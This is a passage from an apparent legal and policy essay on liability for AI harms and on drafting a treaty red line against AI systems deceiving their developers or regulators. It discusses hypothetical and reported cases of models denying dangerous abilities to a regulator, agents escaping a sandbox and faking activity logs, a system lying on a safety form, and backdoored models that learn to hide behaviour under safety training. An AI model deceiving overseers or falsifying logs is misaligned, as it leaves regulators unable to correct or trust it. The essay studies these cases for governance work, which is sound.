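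The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to AI. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's robot dog could not defend itself just by saying that the dog had taught itself to gallop.

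The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. These rules would help a tenant who had no access to the heating system's logs or training records.

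Manufacturers still have defences. They can argue that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, unless it came from software or updates under their control. They can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the argument from unpredictability again, but it is harder to prove than unforeseeability in a negligence case. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer could not rely on its own ignorance. The careful developer in the regulator's case, whose model passed every test that existed, might still succeed with this defence unless its country had excluded it.

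The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data, but not for purely financial losses, so the executive stuck in Matthias's elevator would get nothing for his missed meeting. Companies can't claim at all, which would exclude Hugging Face. People with other losses have to rely on national law, where they will often have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make that easier but dropped it in 2025.

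No American state had enacted a strict liability rule for AI products when Nguyen and colleagues wrote, so courts there apply older product law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

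Judge Conway also declined, at that early point in the case, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. If a later court held that it was speech, the First Amendment could protect the company from some claims. Hilbert explains that American courts have traditionally protected expression when someone intends to convey a particular message. To claim protection as a speaker, a company would want to say that the chatbot's words expressed the company's own message, but to avoid blame it would rather say that nobody at the company chose those words. It could avoid this contradiction by relying on the public's right to receive information, which doesn't depend on the speaker's intent.

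### Judging the system by human standards

Some laws require intent or knowledge, so a company might escape them by letting a machine do what the company could not lawfully tell an employee to do. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that present AI systems don't have intentions as humans do, so the law should hold them to objective standards instead. A court could presume that a system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could require reasonable care. Either way, the people who design, deploy and use the system would have to reduce its risks to a reasonable level and would be liable if they did not.

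One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is defamation. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program can't be frightened into silence, and they would treat its false statements more like a product defect.

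An objective standard doesn't guarantee that the victim wins. ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host, and he sued OpenAI. In 2025, a Georgia court rejected his claim, finding among other things that OpenAI had been neither reckless nor negligent. A standard of reasonable care is also hard to apply to conduct that is wrong only because of its purpose, such as a price cut meant to ruin a rival. In such cases, a court would have to use the other version of the proposal and presume a purpose from what the system did.

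The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (A8833, 2025) and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would do something similar. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored a similar Rhode Island bill in 2025, said her bill was for cases where an AI system "does something harmful that the user never intended" (What's Up Newp, 2025).

Under both bills, the court asks whether an adult human who behaved like the system would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. If the offence requires a state of mind, the court presumes that the system had it whenever a person acting the same way in similar circumstances would have. The developer can try to disprove this, but not by arguing that AI systems can't have mental states. If the conditions are met, the developer is liable no matter how careful it was.

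| | New York's A8833 | Rhode Island's H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost above $100 million | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system |
| Who can claim | Injured people who were not using the model | Any injured person |
| When the developer is not strictly liable because of the user | The user intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | The user intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
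| If the system was as careful as a human doing the same job must be | The developer escapes strict liability, but the victim can still sue for negligence | The developer escapes all liability |

In the tenant's case, a person who had the alarm log and wrote "none" on the form would almost certainly have known the answer was false, so the court would presume that the system knew it too. The developer might argue that the system had never opened the log, so evidence about how it produced the answer would matter a great deal. This presumption gives legal effect to something close to functional intent, but holds the developer liable for it.

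Rhode Island's defence weakens this somewhat. Suppose a developer sells a self-driving lorry knowing that it brakes late in fog, having decided not to pay for a cheap repair. If the lorry still drives as carefully as the law requires of a human driver, the developer could escape even an ordinary negligence claim over a crash in fog, despite its own carelessness. New York's version avoids this because its defence applies only to strict liability.

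Both bills also give the developer a reason to blame the user. If the property company had already caught the system falsifying a repair record, it could reasonably have anticipated the lie on the safety form, and New York's strict liability would not apply. The tenant could still sue both companies for negligence, but she would have to prove it. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed even the narrower liability in Rhode Island's bill, arguing that the original developer has little to no visibility or control over how others use its model. That objection is reasonable when a customer removes the safeguards, but less convincing when the developer's own training made the model likely to lie.

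Neither bill covers defamation, one of the subjects for which Ayres and Balkin proposed their approach, and neither seems close to becoming law. A Rhode Island committee recommended holding H8052 for further study in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). BillTrack50's page on A8833 lists that bill as still in committee in January.

### Crimes with no offender

If the tenant had died, the police might want to charge someone. Lying on a safety form is usually a crime only if the person knows the answer is false, and manslaughter requires at least serious carelessness. The property company's managers did not know about the lie, and if they had reasonable grounds to trust the system, they were not grossly careless either. The system may have had the log and a reason to lie, but a court cannot convict it because it is not a person.

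Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a worse version of the problem. AI agents can already hire people online for small jobs. One advertisement on the site RentAHuman asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a club in Barcelona. Suppose the heating system hires a handyman to take down the carbon monoxide alarms and tells him that new ones will arrive that afternoon. He believes it, so he commits no crime. The law's old solution for such cases is the principle of innocent agency, under which a poisoner who tricks a nurse into giving a patient a fatal dose is the murderer. But here a machine deceived the handyman, so the principle does not identify a guilty person.

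The company is also hard to prosecute. American companies can be guilty of their employees' crimes, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that this "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". Prosecutors could not easily charge the managers as accomplices either because, according to Just Security, accomplices must take part deliberately.

Courts could treat whatever the system does as the act of the person using it. In August 2026, an American appeals court took roughly this view of the federal hacking statute in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose AI tool helps people use websites. According to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026), the court held that the user, not the tool, accesses the site. It may have mattered that the user's own device communicated with Amazon. This reasoning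 can establish that a person committed the forbidden act, but not that they had a guilty mind. In this case it also helped Perplexity.

Krook would fill the gap with new offences. Users and people hired by AI agents would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and guilty of a more serious crime if they knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Punishing someone who deliberately disables a safeguard seems fair. But strict criminal liability seems unfair to the handyman, who would become another moral crumple zone because he knew less than anyone else involved and would be the easiest person to catch.

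A better model might be an offence for managers who have the power to prevent a danger and fail to do so. In 1975, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rats in one of its food warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended or knew of each violation, and his fine was only $250. Heavier penalties would be harder to justify because, according to Mondaq, American courts generally require "some form of personal blameworthiness" before they allow criminal punishment. If every manager had taken real care, none would be blameworthy, and none should go to prison.

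Civil rules can ensure that the tenant's family receives money, but a payment doesn't condemn anyone, and a rich company may treat it as a cost of doing business. This limit matters most when someone was culpable but prosecutors can't prove it. If nobody was culpable, the family faces Danaher's retribution gap.

Private lawsuits also normally require an injury. If the city had sent an inspector anyway and he had found the leak in time, the tenant would have had nothing to sue over, even though the system had told the same lie. Likewise, no one could normally sue over the forty false answers until someone misused the model. Before then, a public authority could act only if a law prohibited the deception itself or required the developer to prevent it.

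## Writing a deception red line that leaves people answerable

A deception red line is an agreed prohibition on AI systems misleading their developers or overseers. Several published texts contain something like one, but they contain little about who is answerable when a system crosses it.

### What existing texts say about deception

The nearest thing to an international draft is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists, and it proposes five red lines. Four concern systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. Under the fifth, which concerns deception, no system "should be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand"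 how likely it is to cross any of the other four, or whether it could.

The model that gave a regulator forty false answers about its hacking ability probably crossed this line, and the regulator would not have to prove that the model meant to deceive. But the words "should be able to" ban an ability rather than conduct. Any model that can convincingly imitate a weaker model on request may have that ability, so the line as written could ban most advanced systems.

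The statement does not identify who has broken the rule when a system crosses the line. Its enforcement roadmap does call for requiring developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines, and for governments to register the most advanced models. It also calls for making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. But it does not specify what a developer must do after its system has crossed a line.

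*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes some deception by AI models a reportable event. One of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" that company's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

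The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million. The law sets no penalty for the deception itself, but it already gives the company a duty based on the model's conduct, which is useful for a red line.

The exception for evaluations lets developers tempt their models to deceive them without reporting every success. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get round its controls. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was running a test designed to measure hacking. Some journalists then described the exception too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law covers only death, injury or catastrophic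 harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the deception clause does not require any injury. Mission Local described all the reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation, although the statute attaches the exception to the deception clause alone. A developer that lost control of a model during a test would still have to report the incident if someone died as a result.

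A state official told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He may have been right, because reporting also requires the risk to be catastrophic. But later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like a deceptive technique used against OpenAI's monitoring.

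SB 53 also leaves it unclear whether the model must have an aim. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the clause as covering a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards", but the word "deliberately" isn't in the statute. Still, using deceptive techniques *to subvert* monitoring suggests a purpose, so a developer could argue that a false log entry was only a mistake. The clause protects developers, not regulators, so the forty answers would fall outside it unless the model had also misled its developer.

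European rules are less direct. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* points out that the Act exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, which is when a developer most needs to know whether its model is misleading it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should assess risks such as loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the code does not bind companies or courts, but the European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories are following it.

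In September 2025, scientists and former politicians launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It warned that some AI systems had already behaved deceptively, but left the wording of the red lines to governments. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) records support, though not full consensus, for red lines on large-scale manipulation, including through deception. Those red lines would mainly protect the public and senior decision-makers. A rule against deceiving overseers has the narrower purpose of keeping the people who check a system from relying on a false picture of it.

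### Proving a mental state or functional intent

A red line needs a trigger, a fact that a regulator must establish first. The trigger could be a mental state in the system, functional intent, a misleading effect, or the developer's knowledge. The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests that a good red line is well defined and measurable, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies consistently in all countries and contexts.

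If a red line required a conscious wish to deceive, no one could measure whether a model had crossed it. A model that writes "I must hide this" in its reasoning may be playing a role, and the absence of such statements doesn't show that it had no conscious wish to deceive. The rule would therefore miss almost every case. A developer could exploit it by hiring experts to dispute machine consciousness for years, or by training its model to say that it has no intentions.

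Functional intent is easier to test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate their definition with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

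Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out a definition of deception from Ward and colleagues' earlier work that uses the same idea. Let S be an agent, T its target, D a decision that T makes, and φ a statement. S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes D.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

"Believes" also refers only to behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

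To state the first condition more exactly, let π be the policy that S follows, π′ an honest alternative, and U the value of a policy to S. S intends T to make the decision d if:

U(π) > U(π′), but U(π′ when D is certain to be d) ≥ U(π)

S does better by lying than by being honest, but would not if T were certain to make the same decision either way.

Sahbane and colleagues give the example of an army that is strong nine times out of ten and an enemy that wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 more for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. A weak army that defends anyway looks strong, escapes attack and gets 2 points. If it honestly retreated, the enemy would attack and it would get 1. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would prefer to retreat and get 3 points, so it is defending in order to prevent an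 attack. The enemy wrongly believes that the army is strong, and the army does not believe this itself, so all three conditions hold.

In the regulator's case, S is the model, T is the regulator, D is the decision about the licence, and φ is "this model cannot write code that exploits flaws in banking software". To test the first condition, the regulator could tell a copy of the model that it has already granted the licence and can't withdraw it. If the copy then admits the ability, the model probably gave its earlier answers to get the licence. To test the third, the regulator could offer the model work that needs the ability, in a setting with no sign of an examiner. If the model accepts the work and does it well, it is not acting as though it lacked the ability.

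These tests can go wrong because the model may not believe what the regulator tells it. Sahbane and colleagues could check every situation in their two small games, but nobody can do that for a language model. Ward and colleagues show that behaviour reveals what an agent intends if two conditions hold. The agent must be "robustly optimal", meaning roughly that it would keep choosing the best action if circumstances changed, and it must change its behaviour only to gain something. Language models are much less consistent, so a developer's expert could dismiss a changed answer as noise.

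A developer that ran the tests itself would have subtler ways to get the result it wanted. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. A model might similarly have two reasons to deny its ability, getting a licence and avoiding retraining. If the developer guaranteed only the licence, an honest answer would still lead to retraining, so the model would keep lying. The developer could then report that the licence had made no difference.

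The result also depends on which honest response the developer uses for comparison. Suppose the developer compared the model's false denials with printing working attack code, which its training had penalised. The model would prefer to deny the ability even if the licence were guaranteed, so it would seem indifferent to the licence. A fair test would compare the denials with a plain "yes".

The most serious problem is that the definition excludes side effects. Suppose the developer trains its model to deny dangerous skills to everyone, because customers find this reassuring. The model gives the regulator the same denial whether or not a licence is at stake, so it has no functional intent to influence the regulator's decision, but the regulator is just as badly misled. Shkolnikov argues that a deceptive objective belongs to the human unless the model itself selects misleading behaviour for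 its expected effect. The developer may well have had such an objective, and a red line that depended on the model's intent would miss it.

Drafters could reduce this problem by including what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Bob would then count as intending to destroy Alice's car. But this would help only if the model in some sense foresaw that the regulator would believe it, and a habit of denial doesn't show that it did.

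### When the model merely erred

Under a functional-intent rule, the developer's most likely defence is that its model was simply mistaken about itself. That is sometimes true. The forty answers do little to rule it out, because a single mistaken self-description could have produced all of them.

The regulator would learn more by asking about both dangerous and harmless abilities. Suppose it asks about twenty of each, all of which the model has, and the model denies having eighteen of the dangerous ones and two of the harmless ones. A general lack of self-knowledge probably wouldn't explain that difference, but training might. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the model could have learned to say "I can't" when "I won't" would have been accurate.

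The regulator could then repeat the questions after guaranteeing the licence and promising not to require retraining. If the model denies only three of the dangerous abilities, the defence that its earlier denials were errors is much weaker. If it still denies eighteen, the defence may be right, or the model may not believe the promise.

A good rule would protect people before anyone has settled whether the model lied or was mistaken. Either way, the regulator has licensed a dangerous product on false information, and somebody has to correct that information. The error defence should at most affect what kind of repair the developer must make and whether it pays a penalty.

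The defence also weakens the developer's own position. If its model cannot describe itself accurately, the developer had no good reason to let the regulator rely on what the model said. A developer that already knew of this limitation should have warned the regulator before the interview.

### Misleading effect and the developer's knowledge

A rule based on effect alone would avoid most of these disputes. The regulator would need the transcript, proof that the model had the ability, and evidence that the answers had created a false belief. Shkolnikov points out that old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers whether or not they had anything that counted as an intention to deceive. The rule could also cover misleading answers that contain no false statement. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites experiments in which language models misled readers about proposed legislation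 with carefully phrased, literally accurate statements.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes a similar proposal. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The proposal concerns hacking more than deception, but the quoted wording would apply regardless of why the model acted.

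An effect rule would catch too much. A regulator might misread an accurate chart, or a small model might make a mistake about a skill nobody had measured. Few people would call either obviously unacceptable. The rule would also miss failed attempts to deceive. If the outside laboratory had published its results on the morning of the interview, the regulator would have known that the model's answers were false, so they would not have misled it.

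A developer could exploit the rule by attaching a warning that "the model's statements about itself may be inaccurate" to every answer, then arguing that no sensible regulator would have relied on them. American consumer protection law suggests a partial solution. An advertising claim can be deceptive if it is *likely* to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, whether or not the advertiser intended this. A red line could similarly depend on whether the system's answers would probably give a reasonably careful examiner a false picture. This test would cover failed attempts to mislead but exclude the examiner's own careless mistakes. The word "consistently" in the Beijing statement also helps by excluding the occasional slip.

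The remaining option is to ask what the developer knew. SB 53 also has a rule of this kind, separate from its deception clause. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely repeated its model's denials would therefore still break the rule if believing them was unreasonable.

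Proof would come from test results, staff messages and employee testimony. Courts already understand this kind of evidence, and it directs attention to the people who made the decisions. But if nobody at the developer knew or should have known about the deception, there would be no breach, and the model could stay on sale even after the laboratory had exposed it.

A developer could also exploit a knowledge rule by not looking, or by keeping outsiders from finding out what it knew. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators OpenAI gave access to after the July intrusion agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated. The investigators could therefore report much more about what the agents did than about whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. A regulator that relied on a knowledge rule would need the power to demand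 documents.

### The regulator's case under each trigger

The regulator's case could have two versions. In one, the developer ran the best available tests and found nothing. In the other, an engineer had told her manager two months before the application that the model had written working attack code during an unrelated task, and the manager did nothing. The table assumes that the developer has to answer whenever its system crosses the line, which the Beijing statement doesn't say.

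| Trigger | Did the model or developer cross the line? | Who answers if the developer was careful | Who answers if the manager ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mental state in the system | Nobody can prove it | Nobody | Nobody |
| Functional intent | Yes, if tests show that the model lied to get the licence | The developer, or nobody if the tests are inconclusive | The developer, or nobody if the tests are inconclusive |
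| Misleading effect | Yes | The developer | The developer |
| The developer's knowledge | Only if the developer knew or should have known | Nobody, and the model stays on sale | The developer, and perhaps the manager |
| Misleading effect for duties, knowledge for penalties | Yes | The developer must fix the problem but pays no penalty | The developer must fix the problem and pay a penalty |

Neither functional intent nor misleading effect distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one. The developer's knowledge does, but relying on it alone leaves the public unprotected when everyone was careful. The last row avoids both problems by using misleading effect to decide what has to happen next and the developer's knowledge to decide who deserves to be punished.

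### From a finding to a duty

A treaty could turn the combined approach into five provisions. Some already exist in other texts, while others are suggestions that go further.

| Provision | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| It is a breach if a system repeatedly gives its developer or a public overseer a picture of its dangerous abilities or conduct that would mislead a careful examiner | Adapted from the Beijing statement; the careful examiner is a suggestion |
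| After a finding of breach, the developer must stop the affected use, report it, and demonstrate a repair | SB 53 for reporting, and the Beijing statement for making developers prove safety; the rest is a suggestion |
| No finding about the system reduces the responsibility of any person | The no-transfer rule that diplomats wrote for autonomous weapons |
| After a specific warning, the law presumes that the developer knew of the problem | A suggestion |
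| The state must supervise developers on its territory and answer for failing to | The Beijing statement for registration; the rest is a suggestion |

The finding of breach would be about the system, but every resulting duty would fall on a person, a company or a state. The regulator could write "the model's answers misled us" without first deciding whether anyone was to blame.

A developer that has to stop the affected use should sometimes be able to keep the model running, perhaps by blocking the dangerous requests and limiting new access while it investigates. If hospitals had come to rely on the model, a sudden shutdown could do more harm than the hidden ability. The reporting deadline could be 15 days, as in SB 53. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

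Repairing a deceptive model is harder. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively when they saw a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training. All three failed, and one, which trained the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour, taught them to hide it better. A developer that retrains its model until it answers "yes" forty times may therefore have taught it only to pass that interview.

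A finding of functional intent would be most useful here, because it would increase the developer's duties without excusing anyone. If the model merely erred, the developer could correct the documents and stop relying on the model's self-reports. If the model adapted its answers to the examiner, the developer should also have to measure its abilities in ways that do not depend on its cooperation, and let outsiders repeat the measurements.

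The no-transfer rule needs more careful wording than it received in the weapons talks. Like California's AB 316, it still lets a company argue that it could not have foreseen the machine's behaviour. A treaty could allow evidence about the system to be used in judging what people knew or could have known, but never in deciding whether they must stop, report and repair. The careful developer could then use its clean test results to avoid a penalty, but it would still have to withdraw the false answers.

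### Warnings and supervision

Presuming that the company knew would cover cases where one team sees a problem and another decides to carry on. In the version with the ignored warning, the engineer knew that the model could write attack code, her manager had heard about it, and the executive who signed the application might honestly have known nothing. With the presumption, the regulator would only have to prove that somebody had given the company a specific warning, instead of tracing the information from one person to the next. The company would then have to show why it was still reasonable to go ahead.

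Much would depend on what counts as a warning. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites tests by Meinke and colleagues in which models from several companies deceived people without being trained to. If general research like that counted as a warning, the law would presume that every developer knew about every deception, and the presumption would amount to strict liability. The warning should concern the same model, an earlier version, or a training method that the developer was still using. A reproducible report from an outside laboratory should count, but a vague complaint on social media should not.

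SB 53 already creates some of the necessary records. Large developers must give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must normally share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Executives who have received a report can hardly claim they weren't told. But the law doesn't presume that they knew, and a quarter is a long time to wait while a model is on sale. A presumption of knowledge also seems too harsh a basis for sending anyone to prison, so it should apply only to civil penalties.

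The duty on the state is necessary because a treaty binds governments, and a private company's conduct usually doesn't count as its government's conduct. If the treaty said only that no system may deceive its overseers, a government could reply that a private developer had built the system and that the government itself had broken no promise. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 deals with a similar problem by making states responsible for private companies' space activities and requiring states to authorise and continually supervise them.

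To comply, a state would need people who can test the models. California has begun to regulate who may do some of this work. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one law signed in September sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. From 2029, another will bar unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits. Those audits cover a company's internal controls, processes or systems, so they are more useful for finding out what the developer knew than what its model was aiming at.

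*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies check their claims. This is reasonable when governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules. But for a deception red line, a government would have to check more than the company's claims, because the company may itself have believed a misleading model.

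Governments may also want to exempt themselves. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. An international red line with similar exemptions would leave out many military and intelligence systems, where a hidden ability could be especially dangerous. If secrecy made outside inspection impossible, the agreement could at least require each state to appoint an inspector who did not answer to the agency using the system.

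### Testing, disclosure and excuses

Strict duties could make developers less willing to look for deception. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer doesn't have to report an incident it never discovers.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model misleads examiners. Checking would cost $1 million, and if it found the problem, withdrawing and retraining the model would cost another $50 million. If the developer did not check, outsiders would discover a real problem one time in four, and the developer would then have to spend the same $50 million. Including withdrawal and retraining, checking would cost $11 million on average, compared with $2.5 million for not checking. Checking would be cheaper only if the fine after an outside discovery were more than $170 million.

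SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference, and it might not apply, since the developer had discovered nothing to report. The developer could still be fined for breaking its published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but it writes that framework itself.

Making testing a condition of the licence would be a simpler answer than bigger fines, because the developer could no longer save money by skipping the tests. The treaty could also waive the penalty for a developer that finds the problem itself and reports it promptly, while keeping the duties to stop and repair. American aviation regulators do something similar for pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation to a confidential safety programme.

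Confidentiality is harder to get right. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which probably makes companies more willing to file them, but the public may never learn about a particular incident. The state must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, but a bank won't be able to tell from them whether the model it uses has misled anyone. A better compromise might be to keep technical details secret for a limited time but tell customers who are at risk immediately.

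Researchers also need permission to create deceptive models on purpose, because they need examples of deception to test methods for detecting it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* proposes four levels of safeguards for such research, modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The level depends on how much harm the work could do rather than on what the researchers say they intend. At the highest level, they would have to notify regulators and submit to outside security audits. A red line could exempt research that follows these safeguards, but end the exemption as soon as the deception affects anyone outside the experiment. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to describe embarrassing incidents as tests.

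The objection that any mention of intent invites excuses is partly right, but removing the word "intent" would not prevent them. A developer facing a functional-intent rule will say that its model just made a mistake, and one accused of carelessness will say that its model schemed too cleverly for anyone to notice.

The combined rule makes both excuses less useful. A developer that blames an error must still correct the false impression. One that blames a scheming model must also submit to the more demanding tests. It then avoids a penalty only if it shows that it had no warning and had looked properly. A dishonest developer might still tell the regulator one story and a court another, so the regulator should require a single signed account of what happened and make it available to the court.
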